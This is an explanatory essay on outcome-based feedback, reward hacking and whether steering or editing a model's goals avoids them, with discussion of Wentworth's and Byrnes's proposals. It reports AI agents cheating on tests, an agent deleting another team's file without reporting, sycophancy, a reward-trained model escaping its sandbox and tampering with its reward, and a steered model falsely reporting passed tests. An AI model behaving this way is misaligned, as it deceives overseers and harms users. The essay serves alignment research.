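# Does editing a model's internal objectives avoid the failures of outcome-based feedback?

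## Outcome-based feedback, its failures, and ways to edit a model from inside

Developers usually train a large language model first to predict text, which gives it broad knowledge and skill, and then train it further to shape how it behaves. Much of this later training uses outcome-based feedback, in which a score for the model's outputs or results, such as a human rating or a count of passed tests, determines how the model changes. This is practical because developers have to specify only how to recognise a good answer, not how to produce one. However, the model can learn to produce whatever earns the score, including work that its developers would reject if they looked closely.

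Some researchers want to set or change a model's goals from the inside instead. An internal edit is any direct change to a model's activations (the numbers it computes while running) or weights (the numbers it learned in training) that aims to change its goals or traits. The most ambitious proposal is goal selection, which lets a model learn concepts first and then directly intervenes to make one of them its goal. Whether such edits avoid the failures of outcome-based feedback depends on where each failure starts.

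### How a score changes a model

Outcome-based feedback usually takes the form of reinforcement learning. The model produces several outputs, a scorer rates them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced one version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), where "policy" means the model seen as a rule for choosing outputs. *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning models, describes GRPO as widely used for training models to reason.

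The Chinese company DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, gives a detailed account of the method at scale. For each question the model wrote 16 outputs. A rule checked the final answer to a mathematics problem, and for programming problems a compiler could run the code against a fixed set of test cases. GRPO then turns each score $r_i$ into an "advantage" $A_i$ by comparing it with the other scores in its group of $G$ outputs:

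$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

The update raises the probability of outputs that score above the group average, which have a positive advantage, and lowers the probability of those that score below it. To limit the change, clipping restricts how much a single update gains from moving an output's probability, and a penalty grows as the model drifts from a reference copy of itself. Neither limit depends on how an output earned its score. DeepSeek-AI used a score based only on correctness and formatting to raise its model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%. This improvement largely explains why developers accept the method's faults.

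The main fault of outcome-based feedback is that it can reinforce cheating as strongly as honest work. Suppose a model produces four outputs for a programming task. One solves the problem, one recognises the test inputs and prints the expected answers, and two fail. The scores are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The update therefore reinforces the honest solution and the hack equally. In *DeepSeekMath* every token (a word or fragment of a word) in an output has the advantage of the whole output, so the line of code that cheats gets as much credit as the lines around it. The paper's formula also averages over the length of each output, so it reinforces each token of a short hack more strongly than each token of a long honest solution with the same score.

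The hack also weakens the signal for honest work. If the tests had caught it, the scores would have been 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the honest solution's advantage would have been about 1.73 instead of 1. *STAR-GRPO* (2026) treats this as a structural weakness of the method, because an undeserved reward shifts the group's baseline and so changes every other output's advantage. The effect is worse on a problem that the model cannot yet solve. If three honest attempts fail and one hack passes, the hack gets +1.73 and each honest attempt gets −0.58. Once every output in a group hacks successfully, all the scores equal the mean, and the group provides no signal to move the model back towards honest work.

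Better tests would help with programming, but many tasks have no tests. For those, developers often use a reward model, a second network that learns to predict which answers people or other models would rate higher. DeepSeek-AI did not use reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen the models being trained exploit them in large training runs. It used one for general conversation, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its final reinforcement learning stage, because it had found that more steps with the reward model could lead to reward hacking.

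Goodhart's law is the general name for this pattern: when people optimise a measure, it stops being a good guide to what it was meant to measure. *Better Call Reward* recounts the typical curve, which Gao and colleagues found in 2022. As training moves the model further from its starting point, the true quality of its outputs rises, peaks and then falls, while the score from the reward model keeps improving. There is also a formal version, due to Skalse and colleagues, which *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) restates. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average score that a policy $\pi$ earns on the measure in use, and $J^*(\pi)$ the average it would earn on the true objective. The measure is hackable if the available policies include some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

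$$J(\pi) < J(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J^*(\pi) > J^*(\pi').$$

Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ appears to improve results but makes them worse. This condition is easy to meet. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) summarises the theory as showing that imperfect measures are hackable except under restrictive conditions.

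### Four failures and where each one enters

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. It is easy to see in ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks that Meek and colleagues use, because the test cases are deliberately garbled. A model can pass only by cheating, for example by hard-coding special answers for the faulty tests. The failure occurs at the scoring step, because a passed test counts the same however the model passed it.

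Specification gaming is the wider category. A system satisfies the letter of a stated objective while missing its purpose, whether or not training is under way. One case comes from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of safety tests that the AI security company launched in December 2026. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, an agent whose task was to free up space in a shared build cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and then finished without filing a report. The space was free, as the instruction required. (Gray Swan counts such cases as reward hacking, and usage across the field is loose.)

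Here the wording of the task introduces the fault after training is over. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents, and told some agents that the team would accept any work that passed the visible tests. A third of them cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Among agents who had seen a teammate's cheating accepted, 94% cheated. Whatever effect training had on these models, their context made a very large difference to how often they cheated.

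Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear at the expense of truth or usefulness. Suppose a tenant asks a model whether a lease allows early departure, and mentions being sure that it does when it doesn't. If the tenant rates a reply that agrees above one that politely disagrees, training on that rating pushes the model towards agreement. The rating accurately records what the tenant liked, so the failure comes from using the tenant's approval to measure the quality of the advice. Appearance can also mislead a judge. *Better Call Reward* notes that a lay reader will take an answer full of case citations and Latin phrases as authoritative whether or not it is correct.

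Goal misgeneralization is a different kind of failure because it can happen even when the score is exactly right. The system learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it in new situations. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations. In one, an agent playing the video game CoinRun earned 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still dodged obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

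"Reach the coin" and "go right" had earned the same points on every training level, so the data could not distinguish them, and the agent seems to have learned the easier one. The failure came from this ambiguity, not from a hack, which is why more varied data helps. When the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of training levels, the agents pursued it far more reliably. In another experiment, an agent that had learned to find a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, showing a preference for colour over shape that nobody had intended.

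Researchers often divide such problems into outer alignment, choosing the right objective, and inner alignment, getting the model to pursue it. A score that rewards flattery is an outer alignment failure, while the CoinRun agent is an example of an inner one. Meek and colleagues make a related distinction between reward hacking, which developers can in principle observe during training, and goal misgeneralization, which appears only when conditions change.

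On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes "reward-seeking", in which a language model adapts its behaviour to what it believes its grader rewards. Such a model looks well behaved in training, but it has learned to track the grading process. How common this is remains uncertain. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, and OpenAI devised a test in which a model learns from synthetic documents that its grader wants one thing and another authority wants something else. They then checked whether the model changed which of the two it followed over the course of reinforcement learning. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce their effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after such training, and did not find it.

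### How often current models cheat

The hack rate is the share of attempts in which a model reward hacks. Gray Swan publishes it for 20 models, each averaged over 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks. The lowest rate is 0.8%, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, and Faisal reports 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. These differences show that reward hacking is not an inevitable result of modern training, and an internal edit that halves a weak model's hack rate has to be judged against models that already cheat in fewer than 1% of runs. Gray Swan's scores do not show how OpenAI achieved its rate.

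Other evidence is less reassuring. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in every one of its capability evaluations. According to the trade publication CyberScoop, the models' tendency to cheat was unrelated to their capability, and the researchers suspect that training and alignment techniques are responsible. Anthropic, however, has written that reducing reward hacking in reinforcement learning becomes harder as models advance. Both can be true, because the first finding compares finished models and the second concerns the work needed to keep the rate of reward hacking down.

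There is less data on sycophancy. Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 17.0% on Gray Swan's separate benchmark for it. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects complaints about AI agents from public posts, and an automatic classifier labelled 328 of its 3,607 incidents as sycophancy and 217 as reward hacking. Nobody has verified those reports, but they suggest that users encounter both problems outside the laboratory.

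A model that learns to hack programming exercises for a few extra points may also learn more harmful behaviour. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model at Anthropic on 80 environments they knew to be hackable, to simulate a training run whose developers had made little effort to prevent cheating. The model learned to hack, and it also misbehaved outside those environments. In simulated security tests, it broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside infrastructure to get an answer key. It tampered with its own reward function, and it gave advice on building bioweapons when a grader seemed likely to reward it. The version from before this training never launched an unauthorised attack.

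The model's written reasoning was strongly directed at satisfying the grader or scoring well. In tests without a clear grader, it appeared aligned, and the researchers found no sign of self-preservation or research sabotage. Flawed scoring had therefore produced something like a goal, which ordinary behavioural tests could easily miss. Qi and colleagues conclude that auditors will need new techniques, including ones that look inside the model. Because of the environments they chose, the experiment shows what can happen when scoring flaws are neglected, but it doesn't estimate how often normal training produces such a model.

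### Finding a direction and steering with it

Looking inside a model starts with its activations. A transformer, the network design behind most current language models, passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer reads and adds to a running vector of numbers called the residual stream. Researchers have found that simple concepts often correspond to a direction $v$ in this space, and activations lie further along $v$ when the concept is present. If $v$ has length one, the position of an activation $h$ along it is the scalar projection $p = v^{\top}h$.

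The usual way to find a direction is called difference-in-means. Researchers collect two contrasting sets of examples, run the model on both, and record the activations at one layer. They average each set, subtract one average from the other and scale the result to length one:

$$v = \frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert}$$

Suppose a model had only two numbers in its residual stream, with an average activation of (5, 4) on hacking examples and (1, 4) on honest ones. The difference is (4, 0), which points in the direction (1, 0).

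With real models, most of the skill is in choosing which examples to contrast. Meek and colleagues compared sentences in which a model was hacking with sentences in which it explicitly declined to. For each kind, they first computed a vector for how it differed from the rest of the same transcript, which should keep the subject of any one task from dominating the result. The two vectors pointed partly the same way, with a cosine similarity of 0.35 (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated). The researchers think this is because both kinds of sentence tend to come when the model is deciding what to do, shortly before it acts. Subtracting one vector from the other removed this shared part. A direction found by contrasting hacking sentences with everything else would have tracked whether the model was about to decide as well as whether it was about to cheat.

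A direction can be used as a probe, a simple classifier that detects a concept in activations. It can also be used for steering, which means changing activations along the direction while the model runs. Steering has four basic operations. Addition shifts the activation by a fixed amount $s$. Capping lowers the projection to a threshold $\tau$ if it is above $\tau$, flooring raises it to $\tau$ if it is below, and projecting out sets it to zero. The table applies each operation to the activations (3, 4) and (1, 4), with $v = (1, 0)$.

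| Operation | New activation | (3, 4) becomes | (1, 4) becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, $s = -2$ | $h + s\,v$ | (1, 4) | (−1, 4) |
| Capping, $\tau = 2$ | $h - \max(0,\, p - \tau)\,v$ | (2, 4) | (1, 4) |
| Flooring, $\tau = 2$ | $h + \max(0,\, \tau - p)\,v$ | (3, 4) | (2, 4) |
| Projecting out | $h - p\,v$ | (0, 4) | (0, 4) |

For the first activation the projection is 3. Capping at 2 removes the excess of 1 and gives (2, 4), while adding $-2v$ gives (1, 4). The second activation has a projection of 1, so capping leaves it unchanged, but addition pushes the projection down to −1 even though there was little of the concept to remove. The main argument for activation capping is that, if high values along the direction occur mostly when the model is about to cheat, capping does nothing during the rest of its work. A lower cap acts more strongly but also affects more of the model's ordinary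 reasoning. Meek and colleagues use flooring for the opposite purpose, to add reasoning that refers to a written set of rules against hacking when it would otherwise be missing.

The second number stays at 4 in all four operations. Steering changes the activation only along $v$, but this also affects any unrelated concept that shares that direction.

Weight editing directly changes chosen parameters without ordinary retraining, for example through a rank-one update, which is a simple adjustment to one of the network's matrices. The edited parameters apply to every input until someone changes them back, whereas steering leaves the parameters unchanged and ends when the operator switches it off.

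Capping an activation requires no score, so it avoids the calculation by which GRPO reinforces a hack. This reasoning doesn't extend to a badly worded task or a set of training levels that fits two goals equally well, because the fault in those cases isn't in the score. The question is therefore which of the four failures (reward hacking, specification gaming, sycophancy and goal misgeneralization) an internal edit would avoid, and by what mechanism.

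## The case for choosing a model's goals directly

Supporters of goal selection argue that it avoids the failures caused by scoring because the model doesn't learn its goal from a score. Developers would let the model learn about the world by whatever method works best, then connect one of its concepts, such as kindness, to the part of the system that drives its decisions. Seth Herd, an AI alignment researcher, called this general approach "goals selected from learned knowledge" in 2024. He drew on earlier proposals by John Wentworth, who studies how minds form abstract concepts, and Steven Byrnes, a colleague of Herd's who studies AI that would learn as the brain does. All three proposals are arguments about how future systems might work, not reports of experiments.

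Herd compares training with rewards to teaching an alien about kindness, without a shared language, by showing it many scenes of people helping each other. This might work, but the alien could learn a related idea instead, such as charity in a negative sense. Goal selection is like reading the alien's mind and signaling "that!" whenever it thinks of kindness, which would be more likely to work.

The CoinRun agent had much the same problem as the alien, because its rewards fitted two goals equally well. If the agent had formed a separate concept of the coin, an editor could in principle have chosen that concept directly as its goal.

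### Retargeting a search

The shortest version of the proposal is Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022). Interpretability is the study of what a network's internal activity represents. Another researcher had pointed out to Wentworth that people often proposed complicated training schemes for alignment, then added that the schemes would work much better with good interpretability tools. Wentworth argued that with tools that good, developers could skip the scheme and set the model's goal themselves. He called this strategy "Just Retarget the Search", and it rests on two assumptions.

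The first is that the AI forms an internal concept that would make a suitable target, such as human values, what the user intends, or corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). This depends on some version of Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, that many different kinds of mind will learn roughly the same high-level concepts, which *Alignment targets and the natural abstraction hypothesis* (2023) quotes.

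Wentworth's standard example, explained in *The Plan* (2025), is a gas in a box. The molecules collide chaotically, so uncertainty about their motion grows until only a few quantities, such as total energy, number of particles and volume, help to predict anything. A human, an alien and a superintelligence would all have to summarise the gas in the same way. It is much less clear that human values work like this. One commenter on *The Plan* objected that concepts such as love and humour may come naturally to human minds but not to an AI. Wentworth guessed in 2022 that an AI's internal concepts would express "user intention" more easily than "human values".

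The second assumption is that the AI develops a general-purpose search process, a component that takes in a goal and looks for ways to achieve it. Wentworth's follow-up, *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022), compares this to a route-finding algorithm, which works for any start and end point. Such a process can also call on itself to solve smaller problems. To plan a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, for example, it might first look for one from Los Angeles to Sacramento. Researchers dispute whether trained models contain anything like this, but if they do, the method has three steps:

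1. Find the AI's internal concept for the chosen target.
2. Find the search process.
3. Rewire the search process, or set its input, so that it pursues that concept.

In the comments below the post, Wentworth told the researcher Rohin Shah that the edit should change only the outermost goal. The smaller searches would continue as before, but in service of the new goal.

Wentworth claims that choosing a model's goals directly completely eliminates the inner alignment problem. Ordinary training shapes a system's goal only indirectly, so the system can end up pursuing something that was only correlated with reward. Developers avoid this mismatch if they write the target into the system's search process themselves. He thinks this approach actually reduces the problem, whereas other proposals tend to move the hard part from one component to another.

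Wentworth accepts that the method leaves the problem of outer alignment, since developers still have to choose the right target. He would not want to try it on a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. The target might also stop making sense if the AI came to describe the world in different basic concepts, which researchers call an ontology shift. Developers would probably have to retarget the search repeatedly during training, while the search was still forming, to avoid creating a misaligned AI before they intervened.

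Shah's practical objection was that partial interpretability doesn't help with retargeting, which works only if the tools can find both the concept and the search, and then connect them. In AI debate, by contrast, two models argue in front of a judge, and one of them might use even weak tools to point out that its opponent is thinking about making pathogens. The tools that retargeting needs are still a long way off. At the end of 2025, retargeting was still the last step in Wentworth's plan, but he was researching the theory of abstraction that the first step needs. He described how networks represent the structure of the world as a wide-open question.

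### Editing a value function

Editing a system's goals would be easier if they were in a known place. Byrnes's *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI* (2023) assumes that they are, in a type of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that nobody has yet built. This AGI would have a world model, which predicts what will happen, and a value function or "critic", which rates each thought or plan. The system would act on the plans that the critic rates highly. *Human preferences as RL critic values* similarly argues that critics in general may offer a simpler interface for reading and directly editing what a system values.

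Byrnes explains the edit by imagining someone who comes to adore the moon after a person they admire praises it. They might start collecting moon-themed trading cards, volunteer for a lunar mission and strongly oppose a villain planning to blow the moon up. Only the value they place on one concept has changed, but this affects every plan that includes it.

Byrnes suggests "human flourishing" as the concept for an AGI. The AGI would learn from human language until it understood the phrase. Researchers would then look for the matching activations, perhaps by recording which ones appear when a character in a video says the words. They would edit the value function to give those activations a very high value, and might set the value of everything else to zero.

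As a simplified model, Byrnes treats the value of a plan as a weighted average of the values of the concepts in it:

$$V(\text{plan}) = \sum_i w_i v_i, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

Here $v_i$ is the value of concept $i$, and $w_i$ is the share of the plan made up of that concept. The following table uses invented numbers. The correct edit gives "human flourishing" a value of 10 and everything else 0. The mistaken edit gives the 10 to "someone saying the words 'human flourishing'".

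| Plan | Concepts in the plan | Value after the correct edit | Value after the mistaken edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a free clinic | 0.5 human flourishing, 0.5 buildings and staff | 5 | 0 |
| Play a recording of the words | 0.9 someone saying the words, 0.1 loudspeakers | 0 | 9 |

The mistake is easy to make because both concepts are active when a character in a video says the phrase. Byrnes raises this problem himself and proposes that researchers check a candidate concept before the edit by studying when its neurons are active and what they connect to. The same kind of ambiguity misled the CoinRun agent, since two concepts fit the same data. But an editor has a chance to look for cases that separate the concepts, such as people flourishing without anyone saying the phrase, before the AI acts on either one.

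Even after a correct edit, the simple model scores a plan by how closely it matches the concept, not by how much flourishing it would cause, so a clinic for ten people and one for ten thousand could both score 5.

Byrnes decided against using "I am being corrigible and helpful" as the concept because, to find its activations, researchers would have to observe the AI when it was sincerely helpful, and its behaviour would look the same if it were only pretending. "Human flourishing" avoids this problem because the AI can learn it by watching people.

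### Byrnes's answers to objections

One worry is that the AI would deceive itself into believing that people were flourishing. Byrnes argues that it would not, because it would use its current values to judge any plan to change its own beliefs. A plan to deceive itself would produce no real flourishing, so it would score badly. Similarly, if the moon were under threat, someone who loves it would not tape a paper circle to the ceiling and decide that this was the moon.

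A commenter replied that people do this sort of thing constantly, such as those who value harmony but avoid every conflict, which makes their conflicts harder to resolve. Byrnes agreed that an AI could fail in a similar way even if its developers followed his plan exactly. His argument therefore applies better to deliberate self-deception than to honest mistakes about what serves a goal.

Setting the value of everything else to zero creates another problem. An all-knowing planner could work out that charging its batteries would eventually help people to flourish, but a real system probably needs to value such useful steps directly. Byrnes would therefore let the old values fade gradually while useful steps gained value from the results they led to. The AI might then start to pursue those steps for their own sake, but he hopes they are unlikely to override the goal they serve, because each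 step should gain less value than that goal.

In his simple model, that condition is not enough. Suppose fundraising reaches a value of 6, still well below the 10 for flourishing. If buildings and staff have no value of their own, a plan made up only of fundraising scores 6 and beats the clinic, which scores 5. The AI then chooses a plan that does nothing for flourishing, even though flourishing is still the final goal and has the highest value.

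Byrnes has the least to offer on concepts whose associations can separate. "Human flourishing" is a bundle of associations that usually occur together, but they could stop doing so as the AI learns more or considers unusual plans. If people wanted to turn themselves into something more than human, for example, the result might fit some of those associations and not others. The AI would somehow decide whether that counted as flourishing, and Byrnes says his plan gives developers no control over the decision.

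The plan also needs a period in which the AI understands the concept but cannot yet undermine its developers. Byrnes doesn't know how to guarantee such a period and mostly hopes there will be one. He suggests that isolating the AI, or limiting its early training to passive prediction, might help. He accepts that this step could fail, but the problem doesn't seem unsolvable to him.

### Why a learned concept might make a better goal

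Herd's main argument for this approach is that prediction teaches a model much more than reward does. A passage of 1,000 tokens gives a model 1,000 predictions to compare with what came next. If a grader instead marks the same passage as a right or wrong answer, the model gets at most one bit of information. The concepts a model learns by prediction should therefore be richer than a goal it infers from rewards, and more likely to apply in new situations. Herd thinks this is especially true of systems that understand language. He expects them to generalise fairly well because a word's meaning depends on the words around it.

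This is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. When a reader asked for a source, Herd said he knew of no rigorous comparison and was relying on the success of large language models, which get most of their training from prediction. Even if a training signal carries a lot of information, the model may not have learned the particular concept a developer wants.

Another reader questioned the contrast because reinforcement learning usually starts from a model that has already learned to predict text, so it may also select from concepts the model already has. Herd agreed, and suggested that "explicit goal selection" might have been a better name. The remaining difference is that an editor chooses one concept and can examine it first, while reward can strengthen any concept that leads to high scores. One such concept is "satisfy the grader", which became something like a goal for the model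 that Anthropic trained on hackable tasks.

Besides the methods of Wentworth and Byrnes, Herd includes a third: building an agent around a language model and stating its goal in ordinary words. This uses the model's learned understanding of those words but changes neither its activations nor its weights, so it isn't an internal edit. A badly worded task can still lead to specification gaming, as with the agent that freed up space by deleting another team's file. Herd excludes constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model to follow written principles, because it applies the principles through reinforcement learning.

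Herd also doubts that steering a language model selects a goal at all. His reasoning depends on what he calls a steering subsystem, a part of a system that directs its choices. *Steering subsystems* gives the critic in a reinforcement learning system as a possible example. Connecting a concept to the critic's high ratings makes the system pursue that concept. Herd contrasts this with telling a child that hitting people is bad, which only suggests a goal, because the parent can't set how much the child cares about it.

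Herd thinks language models lack an explicit representation of goals of this kind. Adding a direction for honesty to the residual stream makes the concept more active, but the model may have no component that then uses honesty as the standard for judging plans. Training with GRPO doesn't supply one either, since it works without a critic. Herd still considers steering a possible way to select goals, though not his favourite. If he is right, a steering experiment that lowers a model's hack rate shows that its behaviour changed, but researchers need further evidence to conclude that they changed its goal.

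### Which failures the proposals would remove

The three authors make claims of different strength, and all of them concede that serious problems would remain.

| Author | Failures that should disappear | Failures that could remain |
|---|---|---|
| Wentworth | All inner alignment failures, because developers set the target of the search | A badly chosen target; a target that falls apart after an ontology shift |
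| Byrnes | Deliberate self-deception; most of the continuing pressure to fit desires to a reward, because a single edit sets the main goal | An edit to the wrong concept; useful steps that become goals; concepts that split; an edit that comes too late |
| Herd | Inner alignment failures caused by reward training | A badly chosen or wrongly identified concept; misgeneralization, though it should be easier to prevent; meanings that change with further learning |

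For reward hacking, the case is straightforward as long as no further reward training follows the edit, because a hack can't be reinforced if no score is changing the model. However, developers may not want to give up reinforcement learning, since it greatly improves a model's abilities. Herd accepts that combining it with goal selection would bring back the problems of reward training.

The same argument applies to sycophancy, since the model would no longer learn what to aim for from users' approval. Developers would still have to avoid choosing a concept close to "what pleases the user". Specification gaming depends almost entirely on the choice of target, which is the part of the problem Wentworth leaves unsolved.

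The authors' claims differ most on goal misgeneralization. Wentworth counts the whole inner alignment problem as solved once the search has the right target. Herd agrees that a hidden, competing goal is no longer a concern, but he still expects trouble if the selected concept means something different in a new situation. An AI could faithfully pursue its concept of flourishing and still do something its developers never intended.

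### Fixing desires too early or updating them too much

Two years after his original plan, Byrnes set out this problem more systematically in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025). "Sculpting" is his term for how rewards shape what an AI wants. A brain-like AGI would have two learning algorithms. One updates its beliefs, as when a person learns that Kampala is the capital of Uganda. The other updates its desires, as when someone tries a new activity, enjoys it and wants to do it again.

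The second algorithm keeps updating the AI's desires to match the reward function more closely, including any errors in that function. If the reward includes human approval, an AI whose desires match the reward very closely might kidnap people's families to force them to approve. Byrnes calls this over-sculpting. Developers could stop or limit these updates while the AI continues to learn about the world. This would reduce specification gaming, but it risks under-sculpting, in which the AI keeps desires that later updates would have corrected.

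Byrnes uses this distinction to redefine goal misgeneralization as desires going wrong because nothing updates them, and specification gaming as updates making desires worse. CoinRun illustrates the first, since rewards from a few more varied levels did much to correct the agent's goal. An edit that protects a goal from faulty rewards also blocks useful corrections like this one.

Choosing the right moment to stop would not necessarily help. In ordinary machine learning, stopping early often works because a model tends to learn simple, general patterns before it fits the noise in its data. Byrnes doubts that the desires people want an AI to have are simpler than the unwanted ones. "Don't get caught misleading people" may be no more complicated than "don't mislead people", and he expects the AI to learn it first, because people's annoyance follows directly from catching the AI. If so, the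 AI would not have the right desire at any early stage. He therefore favours selective limits, such as letting useful steps gain value but never enough to compete with the chosen goal.

The AI might also limit the updates itself. A person may refuse to try a cigarette because they don't want to become addicted. An AI with plans for the distant future would generally have a similar reason to avoid experiences that might change its goals. Byrnes considers this a strong tendency but not an inevitable one. This tendency would help preserve a good edit but also make a mistaken one harder to correct.

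The more serious danger of under-sculpting is what Byrnes calls concept extrapolation, the problem of applying a concept in situations very different from those where the AI learned it. The edit gives value to a concept, but the associations that make up the concept keep changing as the AI learns. In *Sharp left turn discourse* (2025), he asks whether a motivation to be obedient or helpful would survive repeated changes to an AI's ideas and options.

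He also thinks that people underestimate this problem because, when they ask whether a strange future counts as human flourishing, they partly consult their own sense of whether it seems good. The concept seems easy to extend to new cases because they use all of their moral judgement to apply it. An AI with an edited value function would have the concept without the human reactions behind it, so it could make mistakes that people would find obvious.

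One reader challenged this part of the argument, replying that models such as Claude Opus already reason well about unfamiliar moral cases, using what they have learned from human culture. Byrnes had anticipated a similar objection and answered that online text is full of science fiction, so even very odd scenarios may not be new to a language model. After the reader's comment, however, he said that his thinking on the issue might have been partly wrong and that he needed more time. This matters for current systems because his plan would be much safer if a model's moral concepts came with the ability to extend them sensibly.

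Another hope is to choose a concept precise enough to keep a single meaning in every future the AI could bring about. Byrnes doesn't know of one that would also be safe for a powerful AI to pursue single-mindedly and help protect society from other dangerous AIs.

The analysis made Byrnes more pessimistic about his own plan. In 2023 he had called it the least bad plan he knew and had no strong reason to think it would fail. He had also kept it separate from his work on designing better reward functions, but he now sees the two as points on one spectrum, with the direct edit at the extreme under-sculpting end. In *My AGI safety research* (December 2025), he wrote that both approaches had severe, possibly unsolvable problems. His main concern about the direct edit was that it conflicts with continuous learning. He was also uneasy about creating a motivation system unlike that of any agent before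 it.

By July 2026, in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes was focusing on the other approach, which takes innate human social and moral drives as a possible starting point. This approach returns to a reward function, but one that could depend on the AI's thoughts as well as its actions. He still considers how to write such a function an unsolved problem.

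## The case that the same failures return, and the case for a limited role

Byrnes's doubts are mostly about what happens after developers have made the right edit. Sceptics question how developers would know that an edit is right in the first place. Developers have to pick a target, find its direction from labelled examples, set the strength of the change and decide whether it worked. At every step they rely on a proxy or on the model's measured behaviour. They can therefore settle on an edit that scores well but doesn't do what they wanted, which is Goodhart's law applied to the developers instead of the model.

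### Where the proxies enter

Wentworth conceded that his method leaves the choice of target unsolved, and the model's concept of the target may also be imprecise. *The pointer resolution problem*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, argues that a system learns a concept only as precisely as its training required. A model's concept of corrigibility could be good enough for predicting text but too vague to serve as a goal.

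A modest fall in cheating after an edit doesn't show that the editor has found the concept responsible. Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, studied cheating on programming tasks whose tests contradict each other. On one such task, the open model Qwen3.6-27B cheated in 97% of runs. Subtracting a direction for "this task is going badly" cut the rate to 39%, subtracting one for desperation cut it to 64%, and subtracting one for the task being impossible cut it to 80%. A random direction made no difference, but a direction for nostalgia cut the rate to 83%, though nostalgia is presumably not why the model cheats.

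Labels are another source of error. Meek and colleagues used a language model to label the sentences in which Qwen3.5-27B was hacking. Checked against human labels, the labeller scored 0.784 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Its instructions also affected the direction that the researchers found. When it looked for sentences that declined to hack, it focused on cases where Qwen chose to submit a failing solution instead. The examples therefore fitted two concepts, declining to hack and submitting, as with the CoinRun agent. As a result, steering away from hacking also pushes Qwen towards finishing the task and submitting. The researchers count honest submissions as one of their outcomes, so part of the improvement could come from Qwen being more likely to stop.

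Strength is the setting an editor is most likely to tune by watching the score. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues expressed it as a fraction of the residual stream's overall size. For runs where the model didn't cheat, they also recorded how often it still pointed out that the tests contradicted each other.

| Strength of subtraction | Hack rate | Replies noting the contradiction, in runs without cheating |
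|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 39% | 99% |
| 0.375 | 10% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 10% |

An editor who looked only at the hack rate would choose a strength of 0.5. At that strength, in 13 of 20 runs, the model repeatedly reported that a test had passed, even just after tool output showed that it had failed. The model had stopped cheating because it no longer recognised its own failures. The obvious control, a solvable version of the task, did not reveal this, because a model that believes it has passed is right there. The model succeeded in all 20 of those runs. Standard benchmarks gave only a hint of the damage, such as a 5.8-point drop on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

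The result also has to be judged, and a judge can miss even gross failures. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) describes steering Gemma-2-9B-IT, a small Google model, towards corrigibility and asking whether it would accept a change to its writing style. At a steering strength of 2, the model answered fluently that it was ready for the challenge. At a strength of 10, its answer was degenerate, but the language model acting as judge still marked it as corrigible. The researchers therefore also filter on fluency, which catches gibberish but might not catch Qwen's readable reports about tests that had not passed.

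### From everyday stories to ranked attempts

How much this matters depends on how heavily the editor relied on the score. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues relied on it very little to find their direction. They used 1,774 short stories, written by the models, about 50 tasks such as tuning a piano or getting a soufflé to rise. The task went well in some stories and badly in others, but the researchers told the models not to say which or use emotional words. They found the direction by difference-in-means and chose the layer that best sorted held-out stories.

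None of the stories involved cheating, so a mistaken idea of what counts as cheating could not have shaped the direction. The researchers used the hack rate only afterwards, to compare strengths and alternative directions.

Meek and colleagues relied more on labelled behaviour, and chose their layer and thresholds on a small validation set. They also produced some directions by optimisation instead of averaging, adjusting a random vector until sentences such as "I should not cheat here" became more likely and the labelled hacking sentences became less likely. When they translated the averaged direction into words, they got "trick" and "disguise". The optimised directions mostly gave fragments they could not interpret. Optimisation produced their most effective vector, but it also made it harder for a person to check what the vector represented.

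Searches can be much larger. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes vectors that increase or decrease a model's relationship-seeking behavior toward its user. The researchers trained 32 vectors on pairs of contrasting replies, searching across 16 layers in two models, and evaluated versions from three points in training, for a total of up to 96 candidates.

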